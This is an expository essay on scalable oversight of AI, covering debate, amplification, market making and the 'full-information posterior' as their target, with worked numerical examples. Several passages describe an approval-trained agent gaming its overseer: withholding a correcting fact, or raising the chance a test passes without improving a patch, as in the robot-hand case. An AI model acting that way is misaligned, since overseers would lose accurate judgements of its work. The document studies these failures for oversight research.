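# The full-information posterior as the target of AI debate, amplification and market-based oversight

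## What the target is and which schemes aim at it

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research on supervising AI systems that know more, or can do more, than whoever checks their work. The checking matters because developers train many systems on ratings. The system gives an answer, a judge (a person, or a smaller model standing in for the person) scores it, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. The judge can score only on the evidence in view, so training rewards answers that look good on that evidence, even if the AI system has further evidence that makes them look bad.

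Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, warns that an overseer without the model's knowledge may approve a plan that seems fine but does serious harm. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, connect this danger to an old problem in economics, in which the seller knows more about a good than the buyer, so the buyer's offers reflect only superficial preferences. When the good is itself information, letting the buyer inspect it before paying does not fully solve the problem, because the buyer may still lack another fact that would change how they interpret it.

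Researchers have proposed several families of schemes for getting good verdicts from a judge in this position, including debate, amplification and market making. Many of these schemes can be read as attempts to reproduce the *full-information posterior*, the conclusion the judge would reach with all the relevant evidence.

### Priors, posteriors and scores

A *prior* is the probability the judge gives to a claim before seeing the evidence at issue. Evidence arrives as signals. A signal $I$ is a question about the world with several possible answers, and $i$ is the answer that actually holds. The *posterior* is the judge's probability for the claim $Y$ after learning that answer:

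$$P(Y \mid I=i) = \frac{P(Y \text{ and } I=i)}{P(I=i)}$$

Among the situations in which the signal reads $i$, the posterior is the share in which $Y$ is true. Moving from prior to posterior in this way is Bayesian updating.

Judges also make choices, which requires a *utility* $U(x)$, a number for how well option $x$ turns out. This usually depends on facts the judge doesn't know, so the judge compares options by *expected utility*, $E[U(x)]$, which is the average of $U(x)$ over the ways the world might be, each weighted by its probability. After the judge learns that $I=i$, the weights change from prior to posterior probabilities, and the expected utility is written $E[U(x) \mid I=i]$.

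A *scoring rule* turns forecasting into a choice of this kind. The forecaster reports a probability $x$ for an event and receives a score that depends on $x$ and on what happens. Under the logarithmic rule, the score is $\log x$ if the event occurs and $\log(1-x)$ if it doesn't. (These numbers are never positive, so closer to zero is better.) A forecaster who believes the probability is $p$ expects to score $p\log x + (1-p)\log(1-x)$. Its slope is $p/x - (1-p)/(1-x)$, which is zero exactly when $x = p$, so the forecaster does best by reporting $p$. Rules that reward honest reporting in this way are called *proper*.

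### The target as a belief and as a decision

Let $K$ stand for everything that counts as relevant evidence. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh take $K$ to be all the information the AI system has. The target then has two forms. As a belief, it is

$$P(Y \mid K),$$

the probability the judge would give to the answer $Y$ after taking in all of $K$. As a decision, it is

$$x_K = \arg\max_x E[U(x) \mid K],$$

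the option the judge would rate highest after taking in all of $K$.

The belief form is a special case of the decision form, since a judge who must choose a forecast and is scored by the logarithmic rule will choose $x = P(Y \mid K)$. For other decisions, the decision form is less strict, because many beliefs can support the same choice. Unlike the belief form, it also depends on what the judge wants.

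Both forms are hypothetical. Nobody expects the judge to read $K$, which for an advanced system would amount to all its knowledge and capabilities. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh put an infinite price on handing over $K$. An oversight scheme has to get the judge to the right conclusion, or near it, with a small selection of the evidence.

### A forecast with two signals

A small forecasting problem from the same paper shows how a selection can go wrong. The paper states the problem abstractly. In the version here, a lender wants the probability that a firm will default this year ($Y$). The two signals are whether the firm has missed a payment ($I_1$) and whether its trade is seasonal ($I_2$). The probabilities below come from the paper, and the counts apply them to 4,800 imaginary firms.

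| Missed payment ($I_1$) | Seasonal trade ($I_2$) | Share of firms | Firms | Defaults | $P(Y \mid I_1, I_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no (0) | no (0) | 15/32 | 2,250 | 180 | 0.08 |
| no (0) | yes (1) | 15/32 | 2,250 | 180 | 0.08 |
| yes (1) | no (0) | 1/24 | 200 | 100 | 0.5 |
| yes (1) | yes (1) | 1/48 | 100 | 20 | 0.2 |

Of the 4,800 firms, 480 default, so the lender's prior is 0.1. Suppose an AI adviser knows that this firm has missed a payment and that its trade is seasonal. If the adviser mentions only the missed payment, the lender looks at the 300 firms in the bottom two rows, of which 120 default, and raises the probability of default to 0.4. If the adviser adds that the trade is seasonal, the lender looks at only the last row, where 20 of 100 firms default, and lowers the probability to 0.2, which is the full-information posterior when $K$ consists of these two facts.

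The missed payment is true and relevant, but hearing about it alone leaves the lender with a worse forecast than hearing nothing. Given both facts, the expected logarithmic score (using natural logarithms) is about −0.500 for a forecast of 0.2, −0.545 for the uninformed forecast of 0.1, and −0.592 for the half-informed forecast of 0.4. The second fact barely changes the forecast by itself, because the default rate among all seasonal firms is 200 in 2,350, or about 0.085. It is useful because it corrects the lender's interpretation of the first. An adviser paid for the immediate change in the lender's forecast would have reason not to mention the second fact.

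Suppose the lender must decide whether to make a loan that gains 1 if the firm repays and loses 2 if it defaults. Lending has an expected utility of $1 - 3p$, so it is worth doing when $p$ is below one third. The lender lends at the prior (expected utility 0.7), refuses after learning of the missed payment (−0.2), and lends again with both facts (0.4). The uninformed lender made the right decision with the wrong belief, so it matters whether a claim that a scheme reaches the target refers to the belief or the decision.

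The adviser in this example can't lie, because the framework doesn't allow an adviser to misreport a signal. To represent lying, one can treat the adviser's statement about the payment as the signal and leave the payment itself unobserved. The lender's probabilities then have to account for how often such statements are false.

### Three families of schemes

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two AI systems each state an answer to a question and then take turns making short statements. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. One side's win is the other's loss, so each debater has a reason to bring up whatever the opponent left out.

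Amplification assumes that a person who can't answer a hard question can still split it into easier ones. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), copies of the current model answer the subquestions and the person combines the results. The model then trains on the combined answer, and the cycle repeats with a somewhat better model. The idealised limit is HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), an endless tree of humans, each of whom can put questions to further copies of the same arrangement.

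Market making, described in *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020), uses two models. One predicts what a human will think about a question at the end of the procedure, and the other produces text to move the human's opinion as far as possible from that prediction. The two alternate until the predictions stop changing. The developer then keeps the predictor and discards the other model.

### Who states the aim

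Hubinger says explicitly that in the limit the predictor should work as an oracle for what the human will think "after seeing all relevant information". Elsewhere in the post, he describes the target as what the human will think after exposure to all possible arguments for or against. The difference doesn't matter for an ideal Bayesian judge, whose beliefs don't change when an argument carries no new evidence. But a good speech can change a real person's mind, and Hubinger allows for equilibria in which false arguments convince the human more than true ones do. In the comments, the researcher Rohin Shah repeats a related worry, that an opinion can stop changing without being correct. So the stated aim is the full-information posterior only if arguments affect the judge's beliefs as evidence should.

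Imitative generalisation, a relative of amplification that Barnes worked out with Paul Christiano, has an equally explicit aim and a more precise definition of $K$. It aims for answers like those a human would give "if they'd learnt from all the data" that the model learnt from. The scheme learns the human's prior and their sense of how well a hypothesis fits the data, while the machine reads the data. Barnes shows that when a Bayesian agent's own probabilities replace the learnt ones, the result equals a correct update on the whole data set, which is $P(Y \mid K)$ with $K$ set to the training data. Barnes calls the scheme more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

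Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call their version "extrapolated volition", meaning a buyer's or rater's most fully informed score for a piece of information. Ideally, the AI system would give the judge the item with the highest expected value given $K$, out of everything it could tell the judge. They show that the mechanism they propose falls short of this ideal. They describe the aim as answering the question "what would the buyer do if she were as smart as the AI?" In their framework, this is the same as asking what the buyer would do with the AI's information, because an ideal Bayesian draws every consequence of the evidence without effort. The two questions differ for a human buyer, who may have the AI's information and still miss some of its consequences.

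Google DeepMind's long-term AI safety team calls this research "amplified oversight". Its aim, stated in *AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024), is supervision close to what a person could give if they fully understood why the system produced its output. Here $K$ is the reasons for one output, which is narrower than everything the system knows.

In the discussion under that post, a critic imagined an inventor presenting a box that supposedly makes electricity forever to a boss who has never heard of conservation of energy and has to judge the claim. One of the team answered that debate could be about what the boss would conclude after thinking for a long time, and that a main point of debate is to oversee claims well without giving the judge an understanding of them. The debaters would break the physics into smaller claims, find one they disagree on, and argue only about that.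 If this works, the boss reaches the full-information verdict without knowing any physics. The critic doubted that it could work for a judge who can't grasp the concepts at all, and the reply was that the team doesn't expect such a wide gap between debater and judge.

It is harder to tell whether debate, as Irving and colleagues first described it, has this target. The judge is told to reward the debater who said the most useful true thing, and the hypothesis is that best play by both sides produces honest information. Neither the instruction nor the hypothesis refers to the judge's own fully informed opinion. But the paper also compares the reason for an answer to a tree of points and counterpoints too big to show anyone, and treats one path through it, chosen by strong opponents, as evidence about the whole. Its leading example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Bali beats Alaska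 until the judge learns that a passport won't arrive in time, and wins again once the judge learns that an expedited one will. The debate stops when the losing side no longer expects to change the judge's mind. The right holiday seems to be the one this judge would choose knowing all of that, which is the decision form of the target.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) suggest that alignment could be defined by the answer people would give if they had their biases pointed out, all the world's knowledge to hand and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell present debate as an algorithm that tries to approximate it, though they are unsure the concept is well defined for actual humans. Hubinger likewise treats debate and market making as estimates of very similar equilibria. The 2019 paper therefore states this aim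 for debate explicitly, while reading it into the 2018 paper is an interpretation.

The claim that amplification in its original form aims at the full-information posterior is entirely an interpretation. Christiano and colleagues write that they have no external measure of a good answer, and that the standard is implicit in how the human decides to combine the answers to subquestions. If all goes well, the trained model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of that human. Equating the team's answer with what one human would conclude from all the evidence assumes that many small judgments, each based on a small part of that evidence, combine into the same conclusion. That may be true for some questions, but it needs an argument.

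### The rival reading: truth as the aim

A simpler account is that these schemes aim at the correct answer and use the judge as an instrument for finding it. What the judge would think under ideal conditions then matters only insofar as it helps to find that answer.

Most experimental work fits this account better. In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits and counted a success when the judge picked the correct digit. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether debate helps a weaker judge give a more accurate reward label to a stronger model's answer. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds accuracy into its definitions. The ability of the judge and of each adviser determines how often each one's initial answer is correct, and the problem counts as scalable oversight when the judge is less capable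 than at least one adviser. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) partly fits the other reading, since it scores the judges' accuracy but also elicits their prior beliefs, which are part of what is needed to work out what the judges ought to conclude.

On many questions the two readings agree. If $K$ settles the matter and the judge draws sensible conclusions from evidence, the full-information posterior puts nearly all its weight on the correct answer. The readings differ when $K$ leaves the matter open. Suppose one of the seasonal firms with a missed payment defaults. The half-informed lender who said 0.4 scores better on that firm than the fully informed one who said 0.2. Over all 100 such firms, though, the fully informed lender scores better on average, −0.500 against −0.592, because that lender's probabilities match the real frequencies.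 A large enough test against real outcomes would therefore favour the posterior.

The simpler account is useful where there is an answer key, because anyone can count correct answers and a correct answer is usually what the developer wanted. It is less useful for questions like the holiday, where the only key is the judge's own informed preference, and for judges whose probabilities are wrong. A lender who wrongly believes that half of all seasonal firms with a missed payment will default would reach 0.5 on the full evidence. A flawless protocol would then also deliver 0.5, and it would score worse in a test against real defaults because of the lender's mistake.

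## Choosing the judge, the prior and the evidence

The full-information posterior $P(Y \mid K)$ has no definite value until someone specifies whose probabilities $P$ represents, what $K$ contains and who does the reasoning. For example, a lender who misreads seasonal firms reaches 0.5 on the full evidence, while one who reads them correctly reaches 0.2 on the same evidence, and both figures are full-information posteriors. Without those specifications, a claim that a scheme reaches "the" informed verdict can be true on one reading and false on another.

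### The judge

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, explain why a person can't just score everything an AI system does. The person may see only part of the behaviour. They may see all of it but lack the skill to evaluate it, as when someone reads every line of an attempted proof and can't tell whether it is correct. They may also be unable to express what they value as a number. More evidence helps someone who has seen too little, but it doesn't supply skill or self-knowledge. The choice of judge determines how much skill and self-knowledge the target assumes.

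The judge could be an ideal Bayesian who has the human's prior and draws every conclusion correctly. This judge has only one posterior for a given $K$, whatever order the evidence arrives in, and that posterior is easy to compute in a small example. But no human has a complete prior. Two yes-or-no facts about a firm make four combinations, each needing a probability, and thirty such facts make more than a billion. Somebody has to invent most of those numbers, so the target partly reflects that person's opinions.

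The judge could also be the actual person, given ample time. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), this person understands the system's reasons for an output and can reflect on it without limit. This keeps the verdict with someone whose approval matters. It is also partly testable, since a developer can give a rater a week instead of ten minutes and see what changes. But time alone may not remove the person's biases. The same document lists biases that could affect raters, including a tendency to agree and a tendency to favour whatever comes first or last, so the person's final view may depend on the order of the evidence. It suggests avoiding situations where bias is extreme, or correcting for bias with a model of human behaviour. That correction makes the judge somewhat more like the ideal judge.

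A model is a convenient judge for experiments. Researchers can record its answer after it reads a whole document, record it again after it reads only a debate about the document, and repeat this thousands of times. Comparing the answers shows how close debate brings the model to its own informed view, but people may not behave the same way. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports the difference described in its title. The DeepMind document also warns that a weak model may reason too poorly about arguments to stand in for a human.

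### The prior

A prior specifies both an initial probability for $Y$ and how likely each piece of evidence would be if $Y$ were true or false. People can disagree about either.

Disagreement about the opening probability fades as evidence accumulates. Suppose two judges agree that some piece of evidence is four times as likely if a firm is going to default. A judge who starts at 0.1 ends at 0.31, and one who starts at 0.5 ends at 0.80. If the evidence is a thousand times as likely, they end at 0.991 and 0.999, and it hardly matters whose starting point the target uses. Disagreement about what the evidence means is more persistent. If one judge takes missed payments as a sign of default and the other takes them as a sign of a careless bookkeeper, further missed payments may not bring their probabilities closer.

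The case for using the judge's prior is that the answer remains the judge's own. If the purpose of oversight is to keep people in charge, the system should supply information they lack without changing how they weigh it. Imitative generalisation uses the human's prior for roughly this reason. However, the judge's mistakes carry over into the target, as with the seasonal firms.

The AI system's prior may be better informed, and a lender who only wants accurate default forecasts might reasonably prefer it. But nobody chose that prior. It comes from the network's design and training method, and it matters most on questions where past cases give little guidance. In a 2020 issue of the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah, summarising two essays by Paul Christiano, described the prior built into neural networks as significantly worse than human priors. That description applies to networks before they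 learn anything. A model trained on a large share of human writing has absorbed many human assumptions, and anyone can check its forecasts where past cases are plentiful. The objection still holds where forecasts can't be checked this way.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh avoid the choice by assuming that everyone shares one prior. All disagreement then comes from differences in evidence, which makes theorems easier to prove, but there is little reason to expect a real person and a real AI system to share a prior. An experimenter can at least control the judges' initial beliefs, though not how each judge interprets the evidence. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, about half the judges start with a correct general belief and half with an incorrect one, so the researchers can count changes of mind in both directions.

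### The evidence

If $K$ is everything the AI system knows, the target fits the problem that oversight is meant to solve, which is that the system knows more than the judge. It also doesn't require participants to reveal anything they don't know. But the target then changes with the system, so a protocol that came close to it with last year's model may fall short with a stronger model that knows more. It is also impossible to list everything a system knows. (Epistemic dominance, a condition from work on amplification, needs no list because it compares the judge's beliefs with the system's.) Some of that knowledge may be impossible to put into words. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the examples of statistical correlations in a large dataset and concepts with no short description, and holds that oversight should still take such reasons into account.

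A wider $K$ would include everything that anyone could find out. This is closer to what a developer ultimately wants and doesn't depend on any particular system, but it needs a deadline and a budget. Without a deadline, $K$ could include whether the firm defaulted, which anybody can find out by the end of next year. The posterior would then be 0 or 1, and the target would simply be the truth. Measuring a protocol against the wider $K$ also penalizes it for missing facts that none of its participants had.

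The remaining option is everything that could be said. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives a formal version of it. For a question $x$, the answer $y$ is correct if and only if

$$\exists s_1\, \forall r_1\, \exists s_2\, \forall r_2 \cdots \exists s_n\, \forall r_n : \; J(x, y, s_1, r_1, \dots, s_n, r_n) = 1.$$

Here $J$ is a judge that runs quickly and outputs 1 to accept, each $s$ is an argument for $y$, and each $r$ is a reply. In words, there is an opening argument for $y$ such that, whatever the reply, there is a further argument for $y$, and so on, and the judge accepts after the opponent's last reply. The definition doesn't use a list of facts, which suits a judge with limited reasoning ability, because an argument can matter without containing any new fact. In the mathematical setting, the definition can't give a wrong answer, since the judge's acceptance is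 part of what "correct" means. But if a person replaces $J$, the possible arguments include ones that would fool that person.

Whether $K$ should include the AI system's own opinion is a separate decision. An ideal judge would treat that opinion as one more signal and give it the right weight, but human raters have trouble doing so. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave people an AI assistant for checking facts and found that showing its explanation, confidence and label led them to rely on it too much. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. This is a reason to leave the system's conclusion out of $K$ when the judge is human, and to keep the material behind it.

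### Christiano's model of adequate oversight

A model that Paul Christiano set out in 2016 shows how the prior and the evidence interact when a system is trained on approval. An agent chooses an action $a$, and $f(a)$ is how good the action is. The agent acts on evidence $E_1$. Afterwards an overseer sees evidence $E_0$ and gives an approval score equal to their own estimate of $f(a)$. Write $\mathbb{E}_0$ for an average taken with the overseer's probabilities, and $\mathbb{E}_1$ and $P_1$ for the agent's averages and probabilities. An agent that maximises expected approval then maximises

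$$\sum_{E_0} \mathbb{E}_0[f(a)\mid E_0]\; P_1(E_0\mid E_1).$$

This is a mixture. The agent forecasts what the overseer will see, and the overseer decides what it means.

The agent's own best estimate of $f(a)$ splits up in the same way, over the evidence that might turn up:

$$\mathbb{E}_1[f(a)\mid E_1] = \sum_{E_0} \mathbb{E}_1[f(a)\mid E_0, E_1]\; P_1(E_0\mid E_1).$$

Subtracting the second sum from the first gives

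$$\sum_{E_0} \Big(\mathbb{E}_0[f(a)\mid E_0] - \mathbb{E}_1[f(a)\mid E_0, E_1]\Big)\, P_1(E_0\mid E_1).$$

The two agree if the bracket is zero for every $E_0$ that the agent thinks possible. That happens when the overseer and the agent share a prior and $E_0$ contains everything in $E_1$ that bears on $f(a)$. The two can also agree when the brackets are not all zero, because positive and negative ones can cancel. Even if the two differ, they rank the actions the same way as long as the difference is the same for every action. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an online encyclopaedia entry, states a condition of this kind. From the agent's point of view, maximising approval is the same as maximising real value if approval is an "efficient estimate" of that value relative to the agent, which roughly means that the agent cannot predict which way the overseer will err.

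Suppose the action is to submit a software patch, and $f(a)$ is 1 if the patch works and 0 if it doesn't. The agent thinks the patch has a 0.7 probability of passing a test.

| Test result | Agent's forecast | Overseer's estimate | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| fail | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| average | | 0.69 | 0.51 |

Expected approval of the first patch is $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.69$, while the agent's own estimate that it works is $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.51$. If the judge and the agent both give a second patch a 0.6 chance of working whatever the test shows, an agent trained on approval submits the first patch, although it believes the second is more likely to work.

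Whether that is a failure of oversight depends on why the two read the test differently. The agent may know that the test skips the most common form of the fault. If they share a prior and the agent has at least the overseer's evidence, the overseer would also say 0.6 after a pass on learning this, so 0.9 is wrong by the overseer's own standards. Alternatively, both may know everything about the test, and the overseer may simply trust passing tests more. In that case, 0.9 is already the full-information posterior after a pass under the judge's prior, and the agent's disagreement does not change it. The table is the same in both cases. The 0.69 may also not be anyone's belief, since an overseer who expected a pass with probability 0.5 would put the patch at 0.55 before the test.

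The formula also takes the agent's forecast of the evidence as fixed. If the action affects what the overseer sees, the forecast must also depend on $a$, and the agent can gain by improving the evidence instead of the work. Raising the chance of a pass from 0.7 to 0.9 lifts expected approval to 0.83 even if the patch is no better. Lang and Forré recall an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré propose modeling what the evaluators believed, without giving them any more information. A developer who knows that an evaluator thought the hand had grasped the ball can then credit the approval to grasping.

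### Arguments the overseer has not found

The model lets the agent and the overseer differ in their priors and evidence, but not in their reasoning. Suppose both have the same source code and the same prior, but only the agent works out from the code that the patch fails on negative numbers. The overseer still says 0.9, so the two disagree even though the conditions for agreement hold.

Adding the argument to $E_1$ as another signal doesn't fix this, because an argument without new evidence can't change an ideal Bayesian's beliefs. The model would need a prior under which someone can be unsure what follows from what they know, but it then no longer guarantees the single informed answer that made ideal judges attractive.

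Arbital gives examples in which even an overseer smarter than the agent can't tell from an output alone whether it is good. One uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. Suppose good outputs are the strings this function produces from inputs beginning with 111. The agent can reveal its input, and the overseer can quickly check it. In the reverse case, good outputs are strings that don't come from any short input of that kind. An agent that honestly picked its string at random has no short proof that the string is good, although there is a short proof against any bad string. A commenter on the entry points out that realistic questions will have many arguments on both sides, and asks how to draw out the negative ones. So a target for limited judges has to specify which arguments the judge hears, as well as which facts.

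### The cost of reading everything

A judge given all of $K$ may be unable to understand it or may not have time to check it. Arbital's objection to letting the overseer see the agent's thought processes is that the overseer would have to understand how the agent's mind works. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a legal contract of several thousand pages, which expert lawyers would take so long to check that rating even one would be prohibitively expensive. A second AI system might point to a flaw in a few lines, which a person could judge quickly.

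An invented example shows how the burden of reading affects the target. A hospital must either sign a 3,000-page supply contract or send it back. Signing is worth 10 if the supplier can't raise prices without the hospital's consent and −90 if it can, while sending the contract back is worth 0. The hospital's lawyer starts with a probability of 0.05 that the supplier can, and reading each page lowers utility by 0.01. Signing unread has an expected utility of $0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 90 = 5$. Reading everything would raise this to 9.5 at best, before subtracting 30 for the reading, so signing unread is sensible given what the lawyer knows.

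Now suppose that page 212 allows any price increase approved by a pricing committee, and page 1,840 lets the supplier appoint the committee. Knowing the whole contract, the lawyer would put the probability at 0.95, signing would be worth −85, and the full-information decision would be to send it back. A system that knows where to look can get the lawyer there for 0.02. If $x_I$ is the option the judge picks after seeing a selection $I$ with price $p(I)$, the best selection maximises

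$$E[U(x_I)\mid K] - p(I).$$

The two pages score −0.02, the whole contract −30 and silence −85.

So "the right decision, counting costs" has two meanings. Before anyone has read anything, it is to sign, but for a system that knows $K$, it is to show the lawyer two pages, after which the contract goes back. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use both standpoints. For training AI systems, their ideal is the selection that is best given $K$. For information markets, they study a recursive inspection protocol, in which a buyer can buy information to help judge the information on offer, and so on to a fixed depth. They prove that, before seeing the offers, a buyer expects to do at least as well under this protocol as under any other that lets the buyer use offers made to help with a decision only after paying for them. The protocol's choices aren't optimal given all the information in the system, because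 with hindsight it would always have been better to make the same final choice without paying for the information that led to it.

Costs can also keep a true argument from being made. In another of their examples, the judge prefers option 0. A low-cost fact favours option 1, a second low-cost fact refutes the first, and a third, which costs 100, restores the first. Full information favours option 1, but nobody offers the first fact because refuting it costs little and defending it costs far more than the decision is worth. They hope to prove, but have not proved, that a mechanism's shortfall never exceeds some measure of the cost of defending the right information.

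### A specification, filled in

Anyone who claims that a protocol reaches the target should state each of these choices. For the hospital's contract, they might be as follows.

| Choice | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Can the supplier raise prices without the hospital's consent? |
| Decision and utilities | Sign (10 if it can't, −90 if it can) or send back (0) |
| Judge | The hospital's lawyer, with as many weeks as the work takes |
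| Prior | The lawyer's own, with 0.05 recorded before opening the contract |
| Evidence set $K$ | The full contract, the hospital's instructions and the relevant law |
| Left out of $K$ | The AI system's own opinion of the contract |
| Arguments | Any reasoning from those texts, with the other side free to reply |
| Reading cost | Ignored in the target; 0.01 a page when scoring a protocol |
| Target belief | 0.95 |
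| Target decision | Send back |

Once the entries are set, we can measure how badly a protocol has done. Suppose an adviser shows the lawyer only page 212. A committee that must approve increases sounds like protection, so the lawyer's probability falls from 0.05 to, say, 0.02, and the hospital signs. The lawyer's belief is then 0.93 away from the full-information posterior and, judged on the full evidence, the decision is worse by 85.

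Changing one entry can change the result. If the judge is a model that reads all 3,000 pages and misses the connection between the two clauses, the target belief might be 0.03, and the adviser who showed only page 212 would seem to have done very well.

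## Testing whether the target has one answer

Even a complete specification, like the one for the hospital's contract, may not determine a single verdict. The same lawyer might arrive at a probability of 0.95 after hearing the supplier's case first and 0.6 after hearing it last. There would then be no more reason to use one number as $P(Y \mid K)$ than the other.

A developer can test whether the target has one answer without knowing the right answer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent around 5,000 résumés to real employers and randomly varied whether the name sounded White or African American. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a call, but most people would agree that the answer shouldn't depend on the name. A developer can test oversight the same way, by changing something that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the verdict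 changes.

### Arguments and the ideal judge

An ideal Bayesian knows every consequence of the evidence, a property philosophers call *logical omniscience*. It follows from the ordinary rules of probability, under which a claim must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) applies this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2, so an ideal Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) points out that a judge with consistent probabilities must likewise be certain of the output of every program that eventually stops.

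Such a judge would learn nothing new from most of the arguments in a debate, like the one about the patch that fails on negative numbers. A theory of real judges has to allow for *logical uncertainty*, which is when someone has the facts but hasn't worked out what follows from them.

One older proposal, which Garrabrant and colleagues trace to Ian Hacking among others, lets a reasoner ignore an implication until someone has proved it, but leaves open what probability to give before the proof. Their own answer is *logical induction*, in which the reasoner's probability for a mathematical statement is the price at which they will buy or sell a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Every day a theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements, and the reasoner revises the prices. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trading program can make unlimited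 profits against these prices while risking only a limited loss.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that some algorithm meets this standard, and that useful behaviour follows from meeting it. A reasoner with no quick way to compute the distant digits of π should give each one about a 10% chance of being a 7, and a logical inductor learns to do so. *Logical Induction* (2016), the full account, adds that a logical inductor learns to predict patterns of truth and falsehood in statements, often long before it has the resources to check them. Its prices also converge to logically consistent limits.

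Logical induction partly repairs the target by replacing "what the judge would conclude from $K$" with "what the judge would come to think about $K$ with more and more time". An argument can help the judge get there sooner. If the answer can be proved from $K$, every logical inductor converges to the same price. But when the background theory neither proves nor refutes a statement, the limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1, and two logical inductors can converge to different prices. The guarantees also concern the long run, so they don't determine what the judge should think about a particular patch at a given time.

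*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) replaces the ideal Bayesian with a judge who meets certain *calibration* conditions, which real systems can satisfy. In the simplest version, about 70% of the claims to which the judge assigns a probability of 0.7 are true. The paper shows that such conditions are enough to prove results about when two parties will agree. But simple calibration allows more than one verdict on the same claim. In the earlier example, a tenth of the firms default, so a lender who says 0.1 for every firm is calibrated, as is one who knows both facts about each firm and says 0.08, 0.2 or 0.5.

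One way to test for dependence on arguments is to give the judge all of $K$, record the verdict, and then present reasoning that uses nothing outside $K$. If the verdict changes, the judge isn't an ideal Bayesian, which is no surprise, and the change may be an improvement. It is more worrying if the final verdict depends on who presents the reasoning. To test this, Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used 15 appeal cases on which the human judges had split, so there was no agreed answer to score against. They held the facts of each case fixed and varied which AI model wrote the arguments for each side. If the verdict follows the more skilled advocate, $K$ alone doesn't determine what that judge will conclude.

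### The order of the evidence

The order of evidence doesn't matter to an ideal Bayesian. This is easiest to see in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and each independent piece of evidence adds or subtracts a fixed amount. A judge who starts at 0.5 and receives evidence of +2 and −2, in either order, ends at 0.5.

Suppose a judge starts at a probability of 0.5 and gives the second item only half its proper weight. If the first item is worth +2 in log-odds and the second −2, the judge ends at $2 - 1 = +1$, a probability of 0.73. Hearing the same items in reverse order, the judge ends at $-2 + 1 = -1$, a probability of 0.27, and so reaches the opposite verdict.

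People often err in the other direction by giving too much weight to the latest item. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports this recency effect when pieces of evidence conflicted. The effect was larger when the conflict was sharper, and it persisted after training. Evidence in a debate usually conflicts.

Model judges' verdicts can also depend on the order in which the candidates appear. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports a test in which four model judges each compared 1,200 pairs of candidates in both orders. When they had to choose a winner, they picked the same position both times, and so reversed their verdict, in 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

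Some of those pairs may have been nearly equal in quality, in which case a reversal does little harm. The paper therefore also lets judges answer "equal" and counts those results separately. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders. It names the same winner both times for 60 pairs, says "equal" both times for 10, says "equal" only once for 12, and reverses its choice for 18. The strict reversal rate is 18%, the total disagreement rate between orders is 30%, and the consistency rate is 70%. Running each order twice also helps, because a model that samples its answers at random will sometimes change its verdict even when the order stays the same.

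Debate complicates the test, since a rebuttal can't come before the claim it rebuts. *When Order Matters* (2026) deals with this by running mirrored debates, which change the speaking order but keep the same models, questions and rules. A longer exchange may reduce some of the effect of speaking order. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tried all six speaking orders for three model debaters, one neutral, one Republican and one Democrat. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, the order shifted the debaters' average attitudes, mostly in the opening statements and first rounds. By the closing remarks, attitudes tended to be the same whether a partisan or the neutral debater had opened. These results describe the debaters' attitudes, however, and a judge who only listens may behave differently.

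The obvious defence is to randomise the order and average the verdicts. For the judge who gives the second item half weight, averaging in log-odds gives the following.

| Evidence | Given in this order | Reversed | Average of the two | Ideal Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2, −2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| +3, −1 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

Averaging over orders gives one answer in both rows, but in the second row it isn't the ideal one. That judge underweights whatever comes second, so the average underweights all the evidence. Randomising the order removes the dependence on order but leaves any bias that is the same in every order. With human judges, each order also needs its own group, because people can't unread the first version.

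### When the AI's answer comes first

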